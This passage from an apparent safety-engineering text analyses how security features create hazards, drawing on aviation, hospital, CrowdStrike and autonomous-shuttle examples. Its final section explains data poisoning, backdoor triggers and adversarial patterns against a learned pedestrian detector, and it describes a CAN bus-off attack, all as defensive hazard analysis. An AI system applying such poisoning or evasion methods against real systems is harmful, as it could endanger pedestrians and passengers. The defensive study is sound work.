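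Finding the hazard would not necessarily have changed the door. BEA considered fingerprint access for the crew, a key for a pilot leaving the cockpit, and moving the door back to put the toilet inside the secure area. It concluded that each would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. It judged an attack in flight the greater threat and recommended no change to door designs. Its eleven recommendations concern pilots' medical fitness, the money they stand to lose and the support available to them. BEA's judgment is defensible, though it did not quantify either risk in its discussion of the door.

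Asking the question could have led to a cheaper, partial protection. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines consider keeping at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, so that a flight attendant could open the door. Airlines in many countries already did this. BEA accepted the potential benefit but pointed out that some pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague sitting beside them. It added that the rule lets one more person into the cockpit, which is also a security risk. Any remedy for a lock's hazards therefore needs the same examination as the lock itself.

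### Scans in the middle of the work

On 8 February 2016 (date from HIPAA Journal, 2016), hospital staff were passing a catheter into a patient's heart when their monitor went black. The monitor was part of Merge Hemo, a system in which a module attached to the patient sends readings to an ordinary PC for display and recording. Antivirus software on the PC had started a scan. The patient lay sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the application. Staff then completed the procedure, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery* reports that the patient was not harmed.

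International Business Times UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* recounts how someone set a heart monitor's antivirus software to scan every hour, against the manufacturer's recommendation. The software ran as configured and did not malfunction in any obvious way. A scan takes processor time and disk access, and it can hold a file open while another program needs it. This is an irritation on an office computer, but on the heart monitor the scan and the clinical display needed the same machine at the same moment, and nothing gave the display priority.

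Accounts differ on who established the cause. International Business Times UK credits an investigation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, whereas Becker's Hospital Review describes an event report that the manufacturer's side filed with the FDA. The difference matters because the manufacturer had the most to gain from the finding, which, according to Healthcare Dive, blamed the customer's setup of the antivirus software.

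Either way, the main protection against this hazard had been a line in an installation guide, which worked only if a hospital technician read it. In a hazard analysis, analysts would have started by asking which resources the scanner shares with the display, and what happens if the scanner uses all of them during a procedure. Those questions lead to stronger measures, such as reserving part of the processor for the display or preventing scans from starting while a patient is connected. On the invented shuttle, a scan that slowed the pedestrian detector would lengthen the stopping distance, just as a late stop command does. The simplest measure is to scan only when the shuttle is parked at its depot.

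Scanners can also do harm by misidentifying files. In April 2016, the same manufacturer began recalling all versions of two systems that store pictures of patients' eyes. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017) attributes the recall to the risk that an antivirus program may mistake a newly captured image for an unwanted file and permanently delete it. A doctor may then have to repeat the examination, or may treat the eye without the picture.

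This hazard would exist even if the processor were idle, so it needs a separate question: what can the feature delete, block or shut down, and what happens if it picks something the system needs? Many security features can do at least one of these things. A network filter might drop the operator's stop command because it arrived in an unusual format, and an intrusion detector might disconnect a lidar that had begun sending data at a higher rate. New files are especially at risk, partly because scanners treat unfamiliar files as suspicious. For the invented shuttle, one such file would be a map delivered this morning that shows a new pedestrian crossing.

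### When the security software is what fails

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that running there lets the software detect every program that starts and every file that changes, block a malicious program before it acts, and start before malware that loads early in the boot process. But an error in the kernel can stop the whole machine, whereas Windows can usually close an ordinary program that makes a serious error and keep running.

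CrowdStrike keeps up with new attacks by sending out small files of detection rules, without changing the program itself. In February 2024 it introduced a type of rule with 21 fields to compare against activity on the computer, but the program supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for about five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the program didn't need to check a value there. On 19 July a new rule had a specific pattern in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

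Several safeguards could have stopped this mistake from reaching customers or limited its effects, but each was flawed or missing. The program that validated the new rule relied on the definition, which specified 21 values, so it found no error. The 12 automated test cases from the development stage all had a wildcard in the last field. The security software did not check the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike also did not release such rules to a few machines first and then to more. Its own account describes the crash as a confluence of these issues. That is fair, although the lack of a staged release seems the most serious to an outsider, because staging would have limited the damage whatever the fault.

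CrowdStrike corrected the file 78 minutes after releasing it. It later added the length check, a test of every field with a real pattern, and staged release, and gave customers more control over when the rules arrive. This is the company's own account of its failure, though it says it hired two outside firms to review the code and the process.

The difficulty for a safety case is how the rules reached the machines. Microsoft runs a certification programme for such software, and CrowdStrike submits each release of its program with the rule files current at the time. CrowdStrike classes later rule files as configuration data, not code, so they arrive without a new certificate. If a shuttle manufacturer installed similar software, it could test the vehicle thoroughly and be running something untested the next day. The manufacturer would have to ask who can change the feature after approval,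 and what happens to the vehicle if the feature crashes.

Delaying updates leaves systems without the rules meant to catch new attacks for longer. The right balance depends on what a crash would do. An office can reasonably install new rules immediately. For the invented shuttle, it would make sense to install them only on parked vehicles, starting with one, and to run the pedestrian detector and the brakes on a separate computer without such software.

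### What the outage did to hospitals

The July outage's effect on safety is best documented in hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, a study in JAMA Network Open, measured the disruption remotely. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025), the researchers selected hospitals that used the Epic patient-record system and had at least one public connection point for exchanging health data. They probed these hospitals' internet-facing systems at regular intervals and noted which ones stopped responding on 19 July.

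*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports some disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Scans of internet addresses alone detected 460 of them, the health-data connections alone detected 206, and both methods detected the other 93. The researchers counted 1,098 separate services that went down. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing medical scans and records, 169 as relevant to running the hospital and 58 as research. They either could not classify the rest or judged them irrelevant to the hospital's current services. Many services were back within six hours, but 43 were out for more than 48 hours. To the researchers' knowledge, these are the first quantified outcomes of the event.

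CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". According to Fierce Healthcare, the company objected that nobody had checked with the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, had CrowdStrike's software installed, or were really down when they failed to respond. CrowdStrike has an obvious interest in disputing the study, but its objection is sound, though limited. The researchers accept that systems can fail to respond for other reasons and that their method detects less of services behind firewalls or in the cloud, so hospitals with simpler networks may be overrepresented. The figure of 759 is best read as the number of hospitals where something stopped responding that day. It may include failures with other causes, and it would miss some failures inside hospitals. The study did not measure injuries.

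*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives an inside view of the disruption at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina with about 14,500 computers and similar devices. ECU Health recorded 8,647 crashes on 19 July, affecting roughly 60% of the devices. Once the corrected file was available, a restart fixed most of them, but a technician had to visit 729 in person, start each in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. Some of these also needed a recovery key because their disks were encrypted, so a feature meant to protect data on stolen computers added a step to the repair.

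Dennis and colleagues report that patient care continued with minimal disruption, but they work for the organisation whose response they describe, which is a reason for some caution. They also mention that the timing was lucky, because the faulty file arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the record system, so only some of the system's servers were running and exposed to the fault.

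### Tests that move machinery

Security testing belongs in the same analysis as a product's security features because it also sends a system inputs that its designers did not expect. Testers usually start with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which ones reply. This is one of the gentlest active tests.

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a short guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a sweep of a live network that controlled robot arms nine feet (2.7 metres) long. During the sweep, one arm whose controller was on standby swung through 180 degrees. A person was in the room but happened to be standing out of reach. In a second case, a sweep intended only to make an inventory froze a control system in a chip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. In a third, consultants testing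 a gas company's office network strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the company could not send gas for four hours.

These are one-paragraph anecdotes without names or dates, more than twenty years old, and they can't show how often tests go wrong. But Duggan's explanation is convincing and likely to hold for some equipment today. Control systems stay in service far longer than office computers, so they often have slow processors and networks that a burst of test traffic can overwhelm. Their software normally handles a narrow range of messages, so careless programming can go unnoticed until a scanner sends something outside that range.

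The guide recommends getting the same information without sending traffic to a working system. To find out which devices are on the network, testers can read the tables in its switches and routers, listen passively, or follow the cables. To find out which services a device offers, they can run a command on the device itself. To look for known weaknesses, they can check the installed software versions against a public list. If they need an active scan, they should run it on a duplicate or a test system. During any assessment, the operators must know that it is under way, and someone able to take manual control must be present where such control is possible.

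A test that avoids disrupting the equipment shows little about what an attacker could do, which is the reason to have a duplicate to test on. A robot arm that swings when it receives a ping was dangerous before the testers arrived, because a misconfigured printer could also have set it off. The flaw belongs in the hazard log whether or not anyone ever attacks, but a technician should discover it with the arm fenced off.

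Active tests on the invented shuttle should take place with the vehicle empty, its drive wheels off the ground, and someone's hand near the emergency stop. The gas company's case also suggests that testers should check the wiring before they scan the ticket reader. The team left ticketing out of the safety analysis on condition that it has no connection to the drive network. If there is a connection, a scan while the shuttle is carrying passengers could endanger them.

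### With nobody there to work around it

Most of these systems were not autonomous. An airliner has a crew, a catheter monitor has a clinical team watching it, and the computers at ECU Health were mostly workstations on desks and wards. The robot arm came closest to being autonomous, but it was on standby. Applying the lessons to a driverless vehicle therefore requires first considering what people did in each case.

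The people in the operating room noticed the black screen at once because several of them were looking at it. If a virus scan stalls the hypothetical shuttle's pedestrian detector, the passengers will see nothing unusual until the shuttle fails to slow down. The team therefore has to design, in advance, another way to detect the stall, such as a simple independent timer that stops the vehicle when the detector misses its deadline.

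Staff also improvised. At ECU Health, many of the mobile phones that clinical staff had received some months earlier still worked, so nurses could keep giving medication when their workstations were down. Informatics staff phoned every unit manager and put sticky notes on computers already reported. None of this was part of the security software's design. An autonomous system has only the alternatives that its engineers built and tested, so a workaround that a person would have found won't be available unless the engineers make it a requirement.

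Repair is also harder, because a crashed shuttle stays wherever it stopped until a technician arrives, while a crashed workstation is on a desk. If the whole fleet takes the same faulty update, all the shuttles stop within minutes of one another, perhaps with one across the ambulance entrance. The remote operator is supposed to handle this, but if the operator's console runs the same security software as the shuttles, it may well crash at the same time, which is another common-cause failure.

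The absence of people can sometimes be an advantage. A rule against installing updates during use can be followed more reliably in a vehicle carrying passengers than in a busy hospital, and the vehicle's engineers can rehearse a failure hundreds of times in simulation. The shuttle has no pilot on board to lock the door, but an operator can command it remotely. The question about authorised people therefore still applies, and the passengers can't reach the operator in person.

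### A checklist for the shuttle's doors

The invented shuttle's manufacturer proposes remote locking because strangers have been climbing into the empty vehicle at night, where they can reach the maintenance socket. The operator would send a "lock" command by radio, and the door buttons inside and outside would stop working until an "unlock" command arrived. The incidents above suggest nine questions about this feature.

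| Question | Answer for remote locking | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Which attack does the feature resist, and could that attack hurt anyone? | A stranger tampers with the drive system through the socket, so yes | Put a separate lock on the socket as well |
| Who could be on the wrong side of it? | Passengers in a smoky cabin, or a nurse outside trying to reach a patient who has collapsed | Lock against entry only, and add an outside release for rescuers |
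| What could an authorised person do with it, or someone using their login? | Hold passengers inside | No remote command can disable the inside release |
| What happens if its power, radio link or software fails? | The doors stay locked | Make both releases mechanical |
| What does it share with a safety function? | The radio link that carries "stop" | Give "stop" priority over door commands |
| What could it wrongly block, refuse or delete? | A genuine "unlock", if the operator's login has expired | Warn the operator well before expiry |
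| Who can change it after approval, and how fast does a change spread? | The manufacturer, to every shuttle overnight | Update one parked shuttle first and test its doors |
| How can the team test it without hurting anyone? | A test command could reach a shuttle in service | Use an empty, parked shuttle with someone at the release |
| Who would have worked around it in an older design? | A driver, by opening the doors by hand | Train porters and the fire team to use the outside release |

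The second row makes the largest difference, and there the shuttle has an advantage over the airliner. On the airliner, the attacker and the rescuer may both be outside the cockpit door. On the shuttle, the strangers are outside and most of the people who need to get through the door in an emergency are inside, so a one-way lock resolves most of the conflict.

The team then has to ask the same questions about its own changes. With a mechanical release inside the cabin, a confused patient could open the door at full speed and fall out. Pulling the handle should therefore first command a stop, then unlock the door once the wheels have stopped. That makes the release depend on a wheel sensor. If the sensor falsely detects movement, the passengers are shut in again, so the door has to open after a fixed delay regardless of the sensor reading, and someone has to calculate that delay.

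The outside release is harder to design, because the night-time stranger could use it too. Requiring a staff badge would keep strangers out, but it would also keep out a fire crew from the town. A breakable cover with an alarm lets anyone in but alerts the operator when it is used. The alarm could also stop the shuttle from driving until a mechanic has inspected it, provided that a porter can still push it clear of the ambulance entrance. With the socket under its own lock, an intruder can do less damage, so the breakable cover looks like the better choice. A security specialist working alone might well have chosen the badge. The hazard log should record both the intruder and the collapsed patient against this decision, and name the person who made it.

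## Setting delays, false alarms and behaviour in doubt

A security feature that passes those nine questions can still hurt someone if its settings are wrong. Three settings matter most: how long the feature may hold up a message, how readily it raises an alarm, and what the vehicle does while it is unclear whether a message is genuine. Security specialists may choose the values, but the safety team can calculate the effect of each choice in metres or injuries.

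### How far the shuttle travels during a check

A vehicle travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and braking at a rate a, stops in a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a.

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the distance covered while they act. The 5-metre figure used for the invented shuttle so far assumed braking at 2.5 m/s² and ignored reaction time. For an emergency stop, suppose that the brakes manage 3 m/s² and that 0.3 seconds pass between a person stepping out and the brakes taking hold. From 5 m/s,

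d = 5 × 0.3 + 5²/(2 × 3) = 1.5 + 4.2 = 5.7 m.

Suppose that a message to the brakes has to wait 0.1 seconds for authentication, a check on who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. The shuttle travels another 0.5 metres and stops in 6.2 metres. It would just have avoided a pedestrian 5.7 metres away without the delay, but now it hits them at 1.7 m/s (6 km/h), which could easily knock over a frail patient.

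The formula also gives the longest delay or highest speed that a fixed stopping distance allows. If the safety case sets a stopping limit of 6 metres, the shuttle has 0.33 metres to spare, so the security checks on the braking path can take at most 67 milliseconds in total. If the checks need the full 0.1 seconds, the team can keep the original stopping distance of 5.7 metres by lowering the top speed to 4.75 m/s.

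Authentication inside a vehicle usually fits such a time budget. According to *Beyond Ethernet* (Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues, 2025), carmakers have used one method, Secure Onboard Communication, in hundreds of millions of systems. *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020) reports a test on the CAN bus of a 2016 Toyota Corolla in which a small controller took 0.786 milliseconds on average to compute an authentication code. The receiver has to repeat the computation, so the two computations take about 1.6 milliseconds, during which the shuttle travels about 8 millimetres. But *WIP* (2023), a work-in-progress paper on car Ethernet networks, cites latency limits below 0.1 milliseconds for some traffic.

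Messages between vehicles need digital signatures, which a receiver can check without sharing a secret with the sender. Yoshizawa, Abidin and colleagues (2026), in *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication*, timed signature methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. They also tried replacing the long signature with a compact proof that the sender holds one, which cut the message size by 75% for the ML-DSA-44 method. These are their times on a commercial on-board radio unit, with the distance the shuttle would cover at full speed:

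| Method | Time to sign or prove | Time to check | Distance at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 3.6 ms | 1 ms | 2 cm |
| ML-DSA-44 with compact proof | 83 ms | 11 ms | 47 cm |
| Slowest variant of SPHINCS+ | 16.1 s | 13 ms | 80 m |

The compact proof saves radio capacity but uses nearly all of the 0.1 seconds. On a laptop, making the same proof took only 18 milliseconds, so the team should measure delays on the computer that will be in the vehicle. The verification times under 10 milliseconds in *CATS* (2025) also come from laptop and desktop processors, so they are encouraging mainly for vehicles with powerful computers. Yoshizawa and colleagues decline to generalise from one unit by one manufacturer.

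An average delay also leaves out messages that never arrive. Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, simulated vehicles broadcasting to a roadside receiver at a city junction. They compared ECDSA, the signature method in current use, with Falcon-512, which resists quantum computers but produces longer signatures. With both methods, the delay averaged about 52 milliseconds against a limit of 100, not counting the time to sign and check. The usual requirement is that 90% of messages arrive. In fairly light traffic with a clear line of sight, 95.4% of the ECDSA messages arrived but only 79.9% of the Falcon messages did, because longer messages take up more of a shared radio channel.

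Splitting a long message into packets causes losses too, since the receiver needs every packet. In *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications*, Blanco-Casal, Rejo-Iglesias and colleagues (2026) tested a default signature with which a hazard warning fills 23 packets. If the network loses 1% of packets independently, the chance of losing the warning is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. Median delays in the same study stayed within 100 milliseconds, so a team that looked only at the delay figures would have approved the signature.

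The budget should use the worst case. *CAST-SecOC* describes a suitable procedure, which calculates the longest time a message could wait on the vehicle's network and then checks whether the measured time for making and verifying the code fits in what remains. The shuttle's team would have to add the time for other processing, which the procedure leaves out. The budget also needs a separate figure for start-up. *Building Automotive Security on Internet Standards* (2025) reports a mean cryptographic overhead of 1.7 milliseconds in an emulation of 660 in-car applications, but a start-up delay of up to a few hundred milliseconds. A driver turning the key would hardly notice that delay, but if a controller restarted while the shuttle was moving, the shuttle would travel 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds.

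Faster checks also have settings. *CAN Disabler* (2026) describes a hardware filter that adds at most 6.25 microseconds of delay. It lets a controller send only listed types of message, and no more often than a set interval allows, but does not authenticate them. If that interval was based on normal driving, the filter might block a brake controller that repeats its command rapidly in an emergency.

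### Eighteen false stops a day

Suppose that 50 of the invented shuttles are in service at several hospitals. Each runs a detector that checks once a second, for ten hours a day, whether someone is feeding it false satellite signals. The detector wrongly raises an alarm in one check in 100,000, which looks like an excellent result on a data sheet. The number of false stops is

50 × 36,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 18 a day, or 6,570 a year.

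If one stop in 10,000 injures a passenger, the detector causes 0.66 injuries a year. To set against that, suppose there is one attack a year, that the detector catches 90% of attacks, and that an undetected attack injures H people on average. The detector then prevents 0.9H injuries a year, and it pays only if

0.9H > 0.66, so H > 0.73.

That result depends on all of these assumptions:

- The shuttles run every day of the year, and the false-alarm rate is the same at every site and in all weather.
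- Every alarm makes the shuttle stop, and each false alarm causes a separate stop.
- A false stop can injure only a passenger, so it never delays an ambulance or causes a collision from behind.
- The fleet suffers one attack a year whether or not it has the detector.
- An attack that the detector catches injures nobody.
- All injuries count equally, whether a bruise or a death.

The attack rate is the weakest of these, since it is little more than a guess. With one attack every ten years, an undetected attack would have to injure more than 7.3 people for the detector to prevent more harm than it causes, which is hard to imagine at 5 m/s. The equal weighting is also doubtful, because a passenger who stumbles is normally less badly hurt than a pedestrian who is run over, and correcting for that would favour the detector.

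Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% lowers the break-even point only from 0.73 injuries to 0.66. A gentler response to alarms would lower it much more. If the shuttle slowed down smoothly at an alarm and that injured one passenger in 100,000 alarms, the break-even point would fall to 0.07.

The team can also change the alarm threshold. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a detector that scores each observation from 0 to 1 by how far it departs from normal driving and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. They add that an inaccurate model of normal behaviour can produce many errors of either kind, and that changing the threshold does not make up for training the detector only on quiet suburban roads.

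Another option is to wait for two alarms in a row. This adds a second of driving on a possibly false position, or 5 metres at full speed. If false alarms were independent, the fleet would have two in a row about once every 15 years. They are unlikely to be independent, because a tall building that reflects satellite signals would affect several checks in succession. The real improvement could therefore be much smaller, and only a trial on the actual routes would show how much.

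At these rates there are about 7,300 false alarms for each real attack detected. A remote operator who has to confirm alarms by hand will soon learn to dismiss them, and the 90% in the calculation holds only if that doesn't happen.

### A braking warning that nobody can verify

Vehicles with the right radio broadcast their position, speed and brake status up to ten times a second. Suppose a delivery van brakes hard beyond a bend, out of the invented shuttle's sight, and the shuttle receives the warning but cannot verify it. An attacker may have forged the warning, or the shuttle may not yet have the key needed to check its signature. In the American scheme that Abrar and colleagues simulated, only every fifth message carries the certificate with that key. A shuttle that has just come within range may therefore travel 2.5 metres in the half second before it can verify anything, and must wait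 another half second if the message with the certificate is lost.

If the shuttle rejects every unverified message, forgeries have no effect, but it will also ignore a real unverified warning from a braking van. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, objects that a filter that drops a real emergency warning to keep out a false one only exchanges one failure for another. Accepting every message, however, would let anyone with a suitable radio make the shuttle brake hard enough to throw its standing passengers forward.

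A rough calculation seems to favour accepting. Let p be the share of unverified warnings that are genuine. Suppose that a hard stop injures someone once in 10,000 times, as before, and that ignoring a genuine warning injures someone once in 100 times. If braking always prevents the collision, it is the better choice whenever

p × 1/100 > 1/10,000, so p > 1/100.

The shuttle should then brake even if 98 warnings in 100 are false. But an attacker who learns the rule can change p by sending as many forged warnings as they like, and each one brings the shuttle to a hard stop.

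Acting cautiously avoids most of this. The shuttle could slow from 5 to 3 m/s at a gentle 1 m/s² while it looks for confirmation. At 3 m/s it can stop in 2.4 metres instead of 5.7, and a forged warning delays it only a little. But slowing down takes two seconds and 8 metres, so it helps little if the van is closer than that. The shuttle then depends on its own sensors, and the team should set the speed limit at the bend assuming that no warning will come.

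Medam proposes a more elaborate version. A program in the vehicle has 10 milliseconds to accept, drop, quarantine or escalate each message, and it escalates when unsure. A roadside computer then compares reports from several vehicles and decides. The two steps together would take less than 60 milliseconds, in which time the shuttle would travel 0.3 metres. Escalating when unsure is sensible, but the design is untested and needs a working radio link to the roadside, so the shuttle would still need a rule for when no answer comes back.

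A verified warning can still be false. A signature shows that an enrolled vehicle sent the message, but Medam points out that a compromised vehicle with valid credentials can sign false data indefinitely. When the shuttle's lidar can detect the van, the shuttle should check even a verified warning against the distance the lidar measures.

Caution suits unverified warnings because a system can safely act in part on a message that would make it more careful. It should not act at all on a message that would make it less careful until that message has been verified. The shuttle should therefore slow down for an unverified "braking" message, ignore an unverified "clear" message from the ambulance entrance, and refuse an unsigned software update.

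### Overrides that let an attacker in

An emergency override skips a normal check because a real emergency may not leave time for it. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) uses the example of an emergency door that also admits intruders. An attacker who can reach the override doesn't need to defeat the check, and one who can stage an emergency may get somebody else to use the override.

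Tsai and colleagues count override signals among a vehicle's points of attack. They recommend authenticating the commands and adding independent safety checks on manual override. But authentication brings back the original difficulty, because the town's fire crew has no login. An override that anyone can use is acceptable if it can do very little. On the invented shuttle, it might allow movement only at 1 m/s and only while someone holds down a switch on the vehicle. The brakes and lidar would keep working, and an alarm would sound. A thief could misuse this override, but only to move one shuttle slowly with the alarm sounding.

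The switch has to be on the vehicle because someone who must be there to use it can do less damage. For the same reason, any passenger should be able to press the emergency stop without a password, but a radio command that stops every shuttle needs strong authentication, since one forged message could halt all 50. If the operator's login fails, the fallback is to send someone to the vehicle.

Some overrides act automatically. On a CAN bus, each controller counts its own transmission errors and disconnects itself when there are too many, so that one broken part cannot disrupt the rest. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain that each error adds 8 to the count and that the controller disconnects when the count exceeds 255. They also describe how an attacker can cause errors by transmitting at the same time as the victim. Thirty-two of these errors in a row would disconnect a healthy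 controller.

### When the vehicle should keep moving

*Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026) describes a vehicle network controller that responds to unusual traffic from a brake actuator by revoking the actuator's key and isolating it, while the other links keep working. Disconnecting a suspect laptop is usually the right response to an intrusion, but the design leaves open the hard question of when it is acceptable to cut off a part that safety depends on.

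Suppose each of the invented shuttle's four brakes supplies a quarter of the braking. Isolating one reduces the braking from 3 to 2.25 m/s² and lengthens the emergency stop from 5.7 to 7.1 metres. If the alarm was false, the security response has disabled a working brake. The shuttle should therefore slow to 4.4 m/s, a speed from which three brakes can still stop it in 5.7 metres, before isolating the suspect brake. This order works only if that brake does nothing dangerous in the meantime. If it is dragging the shuttle to one side, the shuttle should isolate it immediately.

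Stopping altogether is also a safe state only in particular places and at particular times. Besides blocking the ambulance entrance, a stop could leave patients beside a burning building, and an attacker who can trigger it can choose the place. Researchers have studied protection against this kind of attack less than protection against forgery. Of the defence papers on CAN that Serag and colleagues classified, 88 are mainly about protecting the integrity of messages and 5 are mainly about protecting their availability.

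A better default is for the shuttle to keep moving slowly, using only the inputs that aren't in doubt. If its satellite position is in doubt, the lidar and the map can guide it at 1 m/s to a marked bay clear of the entrance. At that speed it stops in under half a metre, and crossing a 12-metre entrance takes 12 seconds. If the camera and the lidar are both in doubt, it has to stop where it is, alert the operator and wait for a porter to push it.

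Tsai and colleagues propose handing control to a verified backup module when the detector reports that the main module is compromised, and they tested their methods on a small research vehicle. For the shuttle, this would make a false alarm far less serious, provided the backup does not get its software from the same update as the main module. The team should test the handover with passengers' weight on board and on the steepest part of the route, because a backup that brakes harshly would cause the injuries it was meant to prevent.

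### What wrong settings look like in service

The team chose these values from estimates, so it should write down what it expects to see and compare that with the vehicles' records. It should expect about 18 false-alarm stops a day, and chance would typically move that by about 4 either way. Thirty stops in a day would suggest that something has changed. If many shuttles stop at the same corner, that suggests a reflection or a jammer. If one shuttle stops at many corners, that suggests its receiver is faulty. If there are no alarms for a week, when the team expects 126, the detector may have stopped running.

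To track delay, the shuttle should record the slowest check of the day and the number of messages that missed their deadline, because an average can stay at 5 milliseconds while one message in a thousand takes half a second. It should also record why it refused each message, since a run of expired certificates means someone should phone the estates department, while a run of bad signatures needs investigating.

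The team should review rejected and downgraded warnings afterwards. If the shuttle ignored a warning about a van and then braked hard four seconds later, the warning was probably genuine. Counting such cases lets the team estimate p from data instead of guessing it, at least for periods without an attack. If porters use the override every morning, the normal procedure is too slow for the job, and someone will eventually tape the switch down.

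Because engineers now base safety decisions on the logs, the logs are part of the safety analysis again. Protecting the entries from tampering is not enough, since an attacker who cannot alter them might still set off harmless false alarms for weeks, wait for the engineers to raise the threshold, and then attack. Engineers should find out what caused the alarms before they loosen a setting because there are too many.

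## Why attacks through data escape ordinary security controls

An attacker can set off false alarms until the engineers raise a threshold, without breaking into anything. Learned components can be manipulated in the same kind of way on a larger scale, because their behaviour comes from data. A data-centred attack makes a learned component misbehave through its training data or the data it receives in operation. Signatures, passwords and firewalls can work as designed while such an attack succeeds, so the safety analysis has to cover it separately.

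### From recordings to a working detector

To train the pedestrian detector in the invented shuttle, the manufacturer drives a shuttle around the hospital for several weeks and saves pictures from its cameras. Labellers at a contractor then draw a box around every person to mark what the detector should find. An attacker who knows when the recording takes place can stage scenes in front of the cameras, and one with a labeller's login can leave out boxes. Developers may also add pictures from public collections. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public data used for training. Altering training data in any of these ways is called data poisoning.

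The detector is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds in pictures, compares the network's boxes with the labellers' boxes and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. For image recognition, developers often start with a network that another organisation has trained on general pictures, which saves much of the cost. An attacker could tamper with that network, or with the open-source libraries that carry out the training, before the shuttle project starts. This could create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the detector might find every pedestrian except those carrying a bag with a particular logo.

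Before release, the team tests the detector on labelled pictures held back from training and counts the people the detector misses. If these pictures come from the same recordings and contractor as the training data, an attacker who could alter the training data can probably alter them too. An attacker who plants a backdoor doesn't need to alter the test pictures, since ordinary ones are unlikely to contain the trigger.

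The vehicles then receive the finished weights by radio, and an attacker with the signing key could substitute others. In service, the cameras supply new pictures several times a second. An input attack alters what the detector receives at this stage. Researchers call this evasion and the altered input an adversarial example.

These stages can form a loop. If the manufacturer retrains the detector on pictures saved in service, anyone who walks past a shuttle can contribute to the detector's training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this weakness in software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain this software as the plant's signals drift, and an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining so that the software later fails to detect a real attack.

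### What ordinary controls leave unchecked

Suppose every picture in the invented shuttle carries a code proving that it came from the front camera and was not changed on the way. If someone tapes a misleading pattern to a bollard, the codes on pictures of that bollard are still valid, because the camera really did take them. Authentication therefore cannot detect misleading content in data from a genuine source.

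The same limit applies to training data. SASWG (2022), a working group on autonomous systems within the Safety Critical Systems Club, suggests checksums as one way to protect data obtained from an outside supplier. A checksum can detect that somebody swapped the file after publication, but not that the data was already poisoned when the publisher released it.

Access controls miss the attack for a different reason. They cover computers and the connections between them, but the attacker with the tape sends no message and uses no login. The camera's traffic keeps its usual format, size and rate, so an intrusion detector raises no alert. The hospital also cannot close off the place where the attack happens, because the shuttle is meant to share the road with pedestrians.

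Repair is also harder. After the CrowdStrike outage, engineers could add the missing length check. A detector that misses people in patterned coats may have no equivalent flaw in its code, which does the arithmetic correctly, and no single weight is wrong. SASWG explains that the training data contains the requirements for a learned component only implicitly, so nobody can review them directly. Teams usually retrain the detector, but this can change its behaviour on other pictures, so they have to repeat their tests. Vassilev and colleagues add that widely used learning methods lack the security proofs that cryptographers can often give. Most defences therefore rely on experiments and may fail against a new attack.

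Ordinary tests also sample the wrong inputs. Suppose the team tests the invented detector on 30,000 randomly chosen pictures of pedestrians and it misses three, or one in 10,000. Suppose too that a certain coat pattern hides its wearer, and that one picture in a million contains that pattern by chance. The probability that the pattern appears in none of the test pictures is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^30,000 ≈ 0.97.

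The test will very probably not reveal the problem, and one in 10,000 will still be a fair estimate of the miss rate for people who choose their clothes without thinking about the detector. But an attacker who knows the pattern can wear the coat, or leave it in a waiting room for somebody else to wear, and the detector will then miss the wearer almost every time.

Finally, all 50 shuttles in the fleet have the same weights, so a pattern that works on one may work on all of them. This is another common-cause failure, and an attacker can cause it without a malicious update. Buying a second detector from another supplier may help less than expected. Vassilev and colleagues report that a single small alteration can make a network misclassify most of the images it is added to, and that such alterations carry over to networks of other designs. SASWG also warns that components voting on an answer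 may be too similar if they share much of their training data.

### Which classes of attack could hurt someone

Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by what the attacker wants to damage (integrity, availability or privacy), then by the access and knowledge the attacker needs. They treat predictive systems, such as the pedestrian detector, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images. Since June 2025, NIST's website has carried a notice of an error on the page with the taxonomy's index of attacks, so it is safer to take the classes from the main text.

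Integrity attacks make a component give wrong answers that suit the attacker. For the invented shuttle they bear directly on safety, because the wrong answer could be "nobody there". They include:

- **Evasion**, which alters the operating input. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the network's design and learns only from its answers.
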